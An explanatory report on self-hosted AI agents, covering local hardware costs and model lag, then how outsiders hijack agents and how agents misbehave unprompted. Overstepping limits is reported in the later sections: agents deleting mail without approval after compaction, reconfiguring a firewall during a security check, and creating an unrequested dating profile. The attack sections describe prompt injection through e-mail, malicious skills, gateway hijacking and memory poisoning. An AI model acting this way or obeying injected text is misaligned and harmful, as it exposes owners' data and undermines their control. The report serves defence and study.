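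An agent's runtime sends the whole message list every round, but the server can keep the attention cache from the previous round and process only what is new. The server can reuse the cache only up to the first change in the list, so if the runtime compacts the list or puts the current time near the top, the server has to reprocess everything after that point.

### Time and electricity for one task

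Suppose a task starts with a 10,000-token input and takes 20 rounds. In each round, the model writes 600 tokens, including its reasoning, and receives 600 tokens of tool results. By the end, the model has written 12,000 tokens and the context has grown to about 33,000. That context just fits on an RTX 5090 with the faster server program.

| Machine and model | Tokens written per second | Time for the task | Electricity, at most |
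|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, dense 27B | almost 60 (measured) | about 3.5 minutes | 0.06 kWh |
| DGX Spark, dense 27B | 12 (measured) | 17 minutes | 0.07 kWh |
| DGX Spark, 122B with 10B active | 18 to 33 (estimated) | 6 to 11 minutes | 0.04 kWh |

The estimate assumes that the larger model runs at between a third and three fifths of its theoretical speed, as the two models HotHardware described did. It excludes the time spent running tools. The electricity figures are based on the DGX Spark's 240-watt power supply and the 1,000 watts of system power NVIDIA specifies for the RTX 5090, so actual consumption should be lower. Reading tokens adds only seconds if the cache is intact. Without the cache, the model would have to read about 428,000 tokens over the 20 rounds, adding about four minutes for the dense model on the DGX Spark.

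At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs less than two cents. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists prices for a hosted copy of the dense model of $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, with 80% off for reused input. At those prices, the same task would cost about nine cents. A DGX Spark, which currently costs about $5,000, would save about eight cents per task and pay for itself after some 62,000 tasks. At 17 minutes each, those tasks would take two years of running day and night.

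Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* is more optimistic and argues that a laptop for local AI pays for itself in cancelled subscriptions within two or three years. That holds for people who would have bought the laptop anyway, or for companies with large bills, such as the security firm that moved its code reviews onto four DGX Sparks, but a $20 monthly subscription costs only $720 over three years. Hardware prices have also risen. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* notes that the machine was announced at $3,000.

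### What local agents manage in practice

In the autumn of 2026, reviewers tried agents on the first laptops with RTX Spark, a chip whose CPU and GPU share up to 128 GB of memory. In Lowyat.NET's *Long Term Review*, the Hermes agent, using the dense Qwen3.8 27B model on a 64 GB laptop, took about eight minutes to build a dashboard showing the load on the laptop's processors. At the DGX Spark's 12 tokens per second, the model would generate fewer than 6,000 tokens in that time, so this was a small job. The fans ran at full speed, and the reviewer found such work impractical on battery power.

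The same agent and model had more trouble with a longer job in Creative Bloq's *I asked Nvidia RTX Spark's AI agent to run Blender for me*. On a 32 GB laptop, the agent made the lighting in a 3D scene warmer and put before and after pictures side by side. It also changed a character's hair colour easily. When the reviewer asked it to add clown make-up, it spent a long time on a rough version and then needed approval for almost every small correction. The reviewer gave up after about half an hour.

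Tom's Guide's *I've been living with Nvidia's RTX Spark for a week* used a 128 GB laptop and a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent took about three hours to build a house in the video game The Sims 4 and kept making the same mistakes with screen coordinates. It was much better at going through two inboxes each morning, drafting replies and writing a to-do list. E-mail is text, and the agent can handle each message separately, whereas the game required it to keep track of a changing picture over hundreds of steps.

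These are impressions from single reviewers, with few repeat runs and no matched test of a remote model. Creative Bloq's *RTX Spark's local AI wants to be your chief of staff* describes a September demonstration in which an office agent stalled halfway through a briefing and the presenter had no reliability figures to offer. Han and Saikumar's 60-task comparison is still better evidence, and in it the local model completed clearly fewer tasks than the remote one.

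Local agents are also slow because of how much the models write. Willison's main complaint is in the title of *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026). The programming blog Pedal Assist Coding found the results good, but some work took 15 to 20 times as long on a Mac Studio as with Claude Sonnet, mainly because the model wrote so many tokens. At its highest reasoning setting, the model took 28.8 minutes per task in tests by Artificial Analysis, even on hosted servers that wrote 64 tokens per second. At that speed, it could write up to 110,000 tokens per task, which would take a DGX Spark about two and a half hours. Lowering the reasoning setting may save more time than buying a faster card, though harder tasks need some of that reasoning.

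Georgi Gerganov used Qwen3.6 27B almost daily for six weeks for "small mundane tasks" in software maintenance, running it on a Mac and on a PC with an RTX 5090 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Gerganov used a stripped-down runtime with a short system prompt, which leaves more of the context window for the task.

### How far behind the frontier?

The most direct measurement for personal hardware comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in August 2025 that models on a single gaming card trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months. Epoch calculated the largest model that fits on the best gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, which was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models up to that size and another through the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average time between the two lines. It was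 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, a little over 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

These tests were mostly single questions and short conversations. The memory calculation allowed for 8,000 tokens, a quarter of NVIDIA's minimum for OpenClaw. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

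In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size lagged the leading models by four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This standard is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in only 5% of the resampled datasets. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the leading model's.

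The four-month figure doesn't apply to a home computer. Qwen3.8-Max, the open-weight model covered in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, has 2.4 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would need more memory than nine DGX Sparks have.

Open-weight models also do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see or train on. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models, which are available only from their providers. The lag was about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of the difference may come from faults in the outside hosting services that companies often use to run private tests on open models. More recent results listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* fall in between, at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September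 and six to seven months for cyber skills in October.

In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point below the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, as Willison reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). In June, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) had matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which came out in March. By this rough comparison, a model that runs on one gaming card was a little over five months behind proprietary models on that index. Willison's judgement was less favourable. He thought the model would have competed with the best proprietary ones a year earlier. For agent work, a lag of about a year is the safer assumption, because the gap for open models in general roughly doubles on private tests and small models have more trouble with long tasks.

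Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so the August numbers aren't comparable with current ones. On the new version, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, against a median of 11 for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis now suggests a newer model, Qwen4 35B A3B, instead. "A3B" means that about 3 billion parameters are active, so this model should also generate text several times faster on a machine like the DGX Spark.

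Osman (2026), who heads a company that helps customers run AI on their own hardware, predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. The prediction rests partly on a study of 51 open models, in which the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, the number needed would fall from 744 billion to 40 billion in 15 months. The prediction had almost come true already by Artificial Analysis' August scores, but the index may miss some of a larger model's advantages. For example, Qwen3.6 27B beat a model with 397 billion parameters on selected coding tests but lost several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. A small model has less room to store facts, though an agent can look many of them up.

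### Phones, small computers and robots

The same two formulas apply to smaller devices. Tom's Guide recommends models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for laptops with 8 to 16 GB of memory, but warns that they perform poorly on anything complex. The table covers a range of hardware, with recent prices where available.

| Hardware | Memory | What fits at 4 bits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | a model with a few billion parameters | about $250 |
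| RTX 5090, card only | 32 GB | dense 27B, limited context | $1,999 at launch |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | mixture of experts with about 120B | about $5,000 |
| PC with two RTX 5090s | 64 GB on the cards | dense 27B, full context | over $13,000 |

The Jetson is a small board that developers also use in robots. TweakTown's *The Best Hardware for Running Local AI* found it good enough for chat, recognising objects on a security camera or running a smart home. A Raspberry Pi 5 can run small language models too, but, like old mini PCs and networked TV boxes, it is usually more useful with a remote model.

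On a phone, the model shares memory with the operating system and other apps. A model with 4 billion parameters needs 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. With a bandwidth of 50 GB per second, it could write at most 25 tokens per second, and fewer once heat forces the phone to slow down. The model family in *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* starts much smaller, below one billion parameters. Its smallest member scores 10 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)*. Models of this size can pick one of a few commands or pull a date out of a message, but they are poor candidates for planning twenty steps.

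A robot also has to react in time. A language model that generates 25 tokens per second takes two seconds to write a 50-token instruction, which is too slow to stop a fall. A separate, faster program therefore usually controls balance and movement, while the language model chooses the next sub-task, such as fetching a cup. The language model can run remotely if the robot can wait safely when the connection drops.

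### Dividing the work

A local model suits tasks that are short, private and easy to check, such as sorting e-mail overnight, summarising documents and making small code changes with tests. It is especially suitable when nobody is waiting for the result, because it can be slower than a cloud service. In one example from Tom's Guide, a local agent took three to four minutes to compare a 50-page PDF with a calendar, while a cloud service took 30 to 60 seconds.

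Remote models are better for long or open-ended work, such as debugging a large program, and for questions that depend on broad knowledge. NVIDIA's *Run OpenClaw with a Local LLM* suggests local models for managing a calendar, tracking projects and research, but recommends larger ones for installing software and fixing installation errors. A failed installation can take many steps to repair, and a wrong command can make the problem worse.

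For work of both kinds, a local model can start the task and call on a remote one when it gets stuck, which was the more private of the two mixtures Han and Saikumar tested. The search company Perplexity now sells a version of this for the DGX Spark and for Linux PCs whose Nvidia cards have at least 24 GB. According to HotHardware, every task starts on the owner's machine, and the agent asks permission before it passes a difficult step to Perplexity's hosted models. The owner should check what each request contains, because the text that makes a step difficult, such as a long exchange with a doctor or a lawyer, may be what the owner wanted to keep at home.

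## How can an outsider take control of a self-hosted agent?

Running the model at home keeps the owner's data away from a model provider, but outsiders can still reach the agent. They can plant text where the agent will read it, persuade the owner to install a malicious skill, or connect to the gateway or the model server. Few of these attacks involve breaking into the computer in the usual sense, because the agent already has the access the attacker wants.

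### Instructions hidden in mail and web pages

Prompt injection works because a language model reads all its input as one sequence of tokens. The runtime marks which parts come from the owner and which from a tool, and training makes the model give the owner's parts more weight. But the marks are tokens too, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Pirch and colleagues contrast this with data execution prevention, which stops an ordinary computer's processor from running code in memory areas meant for data.

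*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction may ask for something that is part of the agent's normal job, such as forwarding a file, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection.

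*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that ranged from home automation to code review. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. Imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate of any technique. One template presented the whole exchange as a simulation, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

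### One poisoned e-mail

If the household agent that watches a parent's inbox for messages from the school can also search old mail and send new messages, an attacker could try to use it to steal a bank statement. The attacker emails the parent what looks like a newsletter, containing a passage written for the agent that asks it to send the latest statement to an outside address.

At the next heartbeat the agent fetches new mail, and the newsletter enters the message list as a tool result. The model should classify it as unrelated to homework, but if the injection works, the model outputs a search for bank statements instead. The runtime executes the search, because searching mail is one of the agent's normal tools, and adds the statement it finds to the message list. The next tool call e-mails the statement to the attacker from the parent's account. The agent then correctly reports that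 there is no homework today.

The owner had approved every tool involved, and the runtime keeps no record of which text led to which tool call. The theft depended on the agent having private data, untrusted input and a channel to the outside at the same time, which security researchers call the lethal trifecta. Without access to old mail, the agent would have had nothing to send. If it had read only messages that really came from the school, it would never have seen the instruction. If it had been able to write only to the parent's Telegram chat, it might have found the statement but could not have sent it to the attacker.

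Data can leave through the web addresses an agent opens, which is easy to overlook. An agent that can open any address can put data into one, and the server that receives the request records it. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the data leaves through a tool and not through the model's provider.

Some attacks cause harm without sending anything out. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent e-mails. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an e-mail about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

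### Malicious skills

A malicious skill can attack through both its description and its code. The description goes into the system prompt, where the model treats text as more authoritative than text from a web page. Any code it includes runs on the owner's machine, often with the same permissions as the agent. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill can also replace a trusted tool with its own version. The model then calls the tool by its familiar name, and the runtime executes the attacker's program.

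Inspecting a skill before installation isn't enough, because a harmless-looking skill can download its real payload later, and its developer can change it in an update. *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities*, a press release from the skill-scanning company ClawSecure, reports 661 code changes among the skills the company monitors. Some of these changes added suspicious behaviour to skills that had been safe. ClawSecure also found that 99.3% of skills came without a file listing the permissions they need, so an owner can't easily tell whether a weather skill also reads browser data.

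Marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026, and nobody has a reliable count of the malicious ones. Pirch and colleagues cite a February report by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that documented hundreds. In March, ClawSecure reported that 539 of some 2,890 popular skills, about 19%, showed signs of a single campaign to steal credentials. That share may well be too high, because ClawSecure was promoting its own scanner and counted signs of a campaign rather than confirmed malware. OpenClaw's marketplace scans its skills with VirusTotal, but *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) still reported new cases in June, including two programs that steal data from Macs.

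### Getting in through the gateway

Anyone who gets past the gateway can use all of the agent's tools. OpenClaw's gateway is local-only by default, but some owners open it to the internet so they can reach their agent from elsewhere. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that the search firm Censys counted 21,639 exposed copies on January 31, 2026. The second-hand figure of 500,000 for April is more than twenty times that number, less than three months later, so the two counts probably used different methods. An exposed gateway may still require a password.

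The default setting was not enough to keep outsiders away. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes an attack, discovered by Oasis Security, that only required the owner to visit a malicious website. A script on the page opened a WebSocket connection from the owner's browser to the OpenClaw gateway on the same computer, which browsers allow. The script could guess passwords without limit because the gateway didn't restrict failed attempts from its own machine. After finding the password, the script registered as a trusted device. This normally requires the owner's confirmation, but the gateway approved local devices automatically. The attacker could then give the agent orders and read its configuration and logs.

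OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, on February 26. It had fixed a related flaw a month earlier. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, that flaw let a malicious page steal the owner's access token and use it to switch off safety controls and run commands. Both attacks went through the owner's browser, so the gateway received what looked like a local connection.

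### Borrowing someone else's model

A local model has its own server program, separate from the gateway. Owners sometimes open this server to their network so that a laptop can use the model on a desktop computer, and a mistake in the settings can open it to everyone. An outsider who finds such a server can use the model but doesn't get the agent's tools or files. The owner pays for the electricity the outsider uses and gets slower answers.

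Attackers look for these servers systematically. Symantec set up a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Many may have been harmless, since researchers and search engines also scan the internet. But in the summer of 2026 the decoy captured the full instructions of an agent built to run on other people's models. The instructions covered about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into websites, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling infected machines. The agent could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

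The attacker's own software did the scanning and break-ins, while the borrowed model planned the steps. Borrowing the model saves the attacker money, hides who is behind the requests, and avoids the risk that a provider will notice the abuse and close the account. The instructions presented credential theft as ordinary development work to get past commercial models' safety training. Symantec published its findings in October. Its decoy didn't execute the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the agent was built to do but not how well it worked.

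### Poisoned memory and other people's data

Text that gets into an agent's memory can take effect long after the agent read it, because the runtime copies relevant memories into later prompts. Suppose an instruction injected through an e-mail makes the agent save a note that a supplier has a new bank account. When the next invoice arrives, perhaps weeks later, the agent fills in the attacker's account number, even if the e-mail has since been deleted.

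Compaction can produce the same result without a deliberate note. If the summary keeps the attacker's sentence but omits that it came from a web page, the sentence becomes part of the agent's own record. Log files were another route until February 2026. The Hacker News reports that outsiders could write text into the logs of an exposed OpenClaw gateway, and agents read their logs to troubleshoot.

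When several people share an agent, one of them can also simply ask it what another has told it. The gateway identifies who sent each message, but the file and memory tools may give everyone the same access.

### Sixteen attacks on four runtimes

Pirch and colleagues tested how well OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw withstand such attacks. They assumed that an attacker can always trick the model, so the runtime has to prevent the damage. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers reset to its freshly installed state before every test so that no attack could benefit from an earlier one. All four agents used Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, the mixture-of-experts model that fits on a DGX Spark.

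In eleven attacks, the attacker was a chat contact whom the gateway had admitted. Most of the other five used a malicious skill. The researchers judged the outcome by monitoring the system rather than relying on the agent's replies. They used eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that reports events such as file changes and network connections as they happen, and tracked any programs and containers that the agent started. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in at least one of three attempts.

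| Type of attack | Number | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching protected files, passwords or settings | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contacting outside people or addresses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Evading logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
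| **Total successful** | **16** | **16** | **11** | **7** | **7** |

IronClaw and Nanobot have the same total, but IronClaw blocked only five attacks. Four others didn't apply because it lacks the features they target. Nanobot blocked eight, and one didn't apply. Its result also depends on a sandbox that is off by default, which the researchers turned on as Nanobot's documentation recommends. Sandboxing made the clearest difference overall. OpenClaw ran without it and failed all five tests in the third row, while the other three runtimes failed two in total.

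Two attacks worked on all four runtimes. In the first, one user gave the agent a secret, and a second user got it by asking. The agent could read both users' sessions because none of the runtimes isolates them. In the second, the attacker had the agent message a person who had never contacted it. These agents are built to reply to messages, but the chat account they use can write to anyone, and no runtime limited the recipients.

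The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models.

| Model | Successful on OpenClaw | Successful on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Changing the model therefore made almost no difference on IronClaw but a large one on OpenClaw. The OpenClaw figures for the other three models are minimums, because the team didn't rewrite failed attacks to suit each model. On IronClaw, a simple prompt injection overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's one refusal. GPT-5.5 carried out the steps to retrieve the other user's secret but blacked out part of it in the reply.

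When both runtimes used GPT-5.5, five attacks, including the message to a stranger, failed on OpenClaw but succeeded on IronClaw. The model's refusals therefore probably depended on the prompt and tools that each runtime supplied. Pirch and colleagues think the agent's identity text makes models more cooperative because it includes instructions to be helpful and gives the impression of a safe environment. Most of the attacks were also plain requests from an approved contact, which a model can't easily recognize as illegitimate unless the runtime gives it rules about who may do what.

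In the test most like a poisoned e-mail, the agent read a file that contained an instruction to run a command. The attack worked on OpenClaw with Qwen but failed with the other three models. The choice of model may therefore matter more for hidden instructions than for most of the other attacks, though one test can't establish this.

The study's other results depend on whom one considers an attacker. Five of the attacks don't require an approved contact to misuse the agent. OpenClaw's developers could argue that the ones that do are outside its security model, because they intend it for one person who trusts it. That argument is weaker now that version 2.0 encourages people to share sessions. The study tested an OpenClaw version from April, with recommended settings and one chat service per agent, and didn't combine attacks into longer chains. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter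 on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default.

### What an audit of the code found

The number of flaws reported in OpenClaw is a poor guide to the danger. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 entries for OpenClaw in the public register of software vulnerabilities by late April 2026, five of them critical. OpenClaw's maintainers say they closed as invalid 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some reported only that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do.

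An outside audit is more informative. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw as part of a programme with OpenAI, in which AI models search open-source software for flaws and engineers check the results. The programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The OpenClaw audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of OpenClaw's own account, says the project has fixed everything that required action.

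The causes are typical of a program that acts in many steps. The agent sometimes dropped a request's restrictions when it passed on part of the work. The same person or resource could have several internal names, so a rule for one name might not apply to another. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. For example, a program might approve access to a harmless file, then open a different file that an attacker has since swapped in under the same name. Long-running tasks could also keep permissions after the owner had withdrawn them.

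Fixing such bugs makes OpenClaw work as its developers intended, but the intended design still puts trusted and untrusted text in one message list and runs commands outside a sandbox by default.

### Are open-weight models easier to hijack?

A fully local agent has to run on an open-weight model, and these models have generally been easier to hijack. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

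Other tests found large differences too, though not always between open and closed models.

| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, share of attempts that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% | Kimi K2: 4.8% |
| Successful competition attacks, run again on all models | Claude Opus 4.5: 2.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Kimi K2: 30%; Qwen3 VL 235B: 53% |
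| Instructions hidden in technical documents | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%; GPT-4o: 55.8% | three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: 84% to 90% |

The first two rows come from Dziemian and colleagues, and the third comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that turn documents into compliance paperwork. The rates aren't comparable across rows because the attacks and the definitions of success differ. Within the competition, the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The small models in the third row are several generations old, so current models of that size may do better.

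The best open-weight models have improved since the DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports tests of agents working with simulated e-mails, calendars and documents. For each model and type of task, the testers picked the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to keep developing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

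That second test covered only one malicious task. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' additional safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any, as they would run on an owner's hardware. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between a hosted and a local model, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training. GLM-5.2 is also far too large for a home computer, so its results are weak evidence about a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

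### What training against injection achieves

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions. One method gives the model an input with an instruction planted in the data, along with two possible answers, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely. Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model included in the competition, had this kind of training. Dziemian and colleagues still group it with the open-weight models, which they describe as generally less robust. Successful attacks on it accumulated faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and reused it.

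Such training works best against attacks that resemble the training examples. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing each result, so a good score against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. Open-weight models also help attackers, because anyone can download the same model and practise on it indefinitely without a provider noticing.

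Even a well-trained model leaves some risk. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the rate against Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, eight would be enough. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and participants never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of its 37 scenarios. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Most of the models ran without reasoning, and when attacks were rerun on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without.

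An attacker may not need to know which model an agent uses. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who finds an attack that works on a strong model can therefore send the same e-mail to thousands of people and expect it to work on many weaker agents.

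The owners of those agents may not learn of an attack, even if it fails. A model that resists an injection usually carries on with the task without alerting the owner. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of many models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, while no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

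## What can go wrong when nobody attacks?

A self-hosted agent can do damage even if everyone it deals with is honest. It may misread what its owner wants, lose a restriction when the runtime shortens its context, or take an unauthorised step to help finish the task.

### A dating profile, an inbox and a firewall

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to see what an OpenClaw agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), the agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and started screening candidates. Luo said he was looking for love, but he hadn't asked the agent to set up a dating profile and didn't recognise himself in it.

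A dating site is a platform, so the agent followed the wording of the request but missed its meaning. A human assistant would probably have checked first, because a dating profile is much more personal than a forum account. Vague requests make such mistakes more likely. In *OverAct* (2026), a test of seven models, agents accessed more information than the request required, and did so much more often when requests were less specific.

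Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an accident with OpenClaw in a post that Willison reproduced on February 23, 2026. She had asked the agent to go through an inbox and propose messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process. It began deleting mail in bulk. One command was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer.

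*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the clearest case of a self-hosted agent taking an unauthorised step. The agent was asked for a basic security check, but it changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the machine. Each tool call looked reasonable given the previous one. The researchers partly blame an ambiguous instruction, but a request to inspect a system doesn't normally include permission to reconfigure it.

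Other incidents are harder to classify. The software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Any of the three causes, or an ordinary bug, could explain this.

### How a summary loses a rule

Yue's explanation is plausible, because researchers have reproduced the effect. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, tools to list, read and delete e-mails, and the same order to wait. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the runtime replaced it with a summary, using the compaction prompt of Pi, the agent program at the core of OpenClaw. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

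In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted mail without approval afterward. The summary kept the instruction to wait for approval in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in two of those. It also deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary lost the instruction.

Repeating the order right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Such a summary contradicts the repeated order, which may explain some of the remaining deletions.

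Compaction prompts usually call for the goal, the current state of the work and the next steps, but not for restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines real sessions with coding agents, in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. It also explains that developers may not notice this loss because benchmark scores barely change after compaction. In benchmarks, the agent can recover most of what it needs from its own files, but a remark that the owner made in the chat may exist nowhere else.

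Rules that apply only to one household or company are the most likely to be broken after compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models such rules, for example never to e-mail anyone outside the company, and later made a request that would break them. Chen also tested general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in context, but after compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for local rules but only 6 for safety norms, which models tend to follow from training even without a reminder.

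Qwen3.6 27B, the model that fits on a gaming card, also broke rules in 30% of runs after compaction. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and zero for GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1's good result depended on its summaries. It broke local rules in 53% of runs when it used summaries written by DeepSeek, compared with 7% when it used its own. An owner who uses a cheaper model for summaries to save time or money may therefore weaken the agent's restrictions without changing the model that acts.

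Chen forced the summaries to be short, so these failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The rule survived in 88% of summaries when the limit was 300 words, but in only 23% when it was 15 words.

Runtimes can largely prevent this kind of loss. In a smaller test by Chen, compaction did no harm to rules in the system prompt, which the runtime left intact. An owner can therefore put standing rules there instead of in a chat message. For restrictions that come up during a task, Wang and colleagues built a separate step that extracts them and adds them back after compaction. It preserved more than 90% of restrictions, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. A runtime can also shorten the list by replacing old tool results with placeholders, without changing the owner's words. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this worked as well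 as summarising on a set of software tasks and cost less.

Long-term memory has a similar problem. Suppose an agent notes that it may use a credit card for dentist's bills. If the runtime later merges the agent's notes, it might keep the permission to use the card but drop the restriction to dentist's bills. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each memory with what it authorised eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

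### Does better planning lead to more overreach?

A better planner makes fewer mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder or losing track of a date, but it also finds more ways to reach a goal. If an airline's website rejects a refund request, a weak agent may give up. A stronger one might write to customer service, dispute the payment with the bank or falsely claim a medical emergency. The owner would approve of only some of these steps.

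To see how much this could matter, suppose the owner would refuse 5% of all possible routes to a goal, and each route the agent finds is an independent draw. A weaker agent that finds two routes has a 10% chance of finding at least one the owner would refuse. A stronger agent that finds 20 has a 64% chance, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. If the weaker agent takes such a route in half the tasks where it finds one, it oversteps in about 5% of all tasks. To overstep no more often, the stronger agent has to turn such routes down in more than 92% of the tasks where it finds one.

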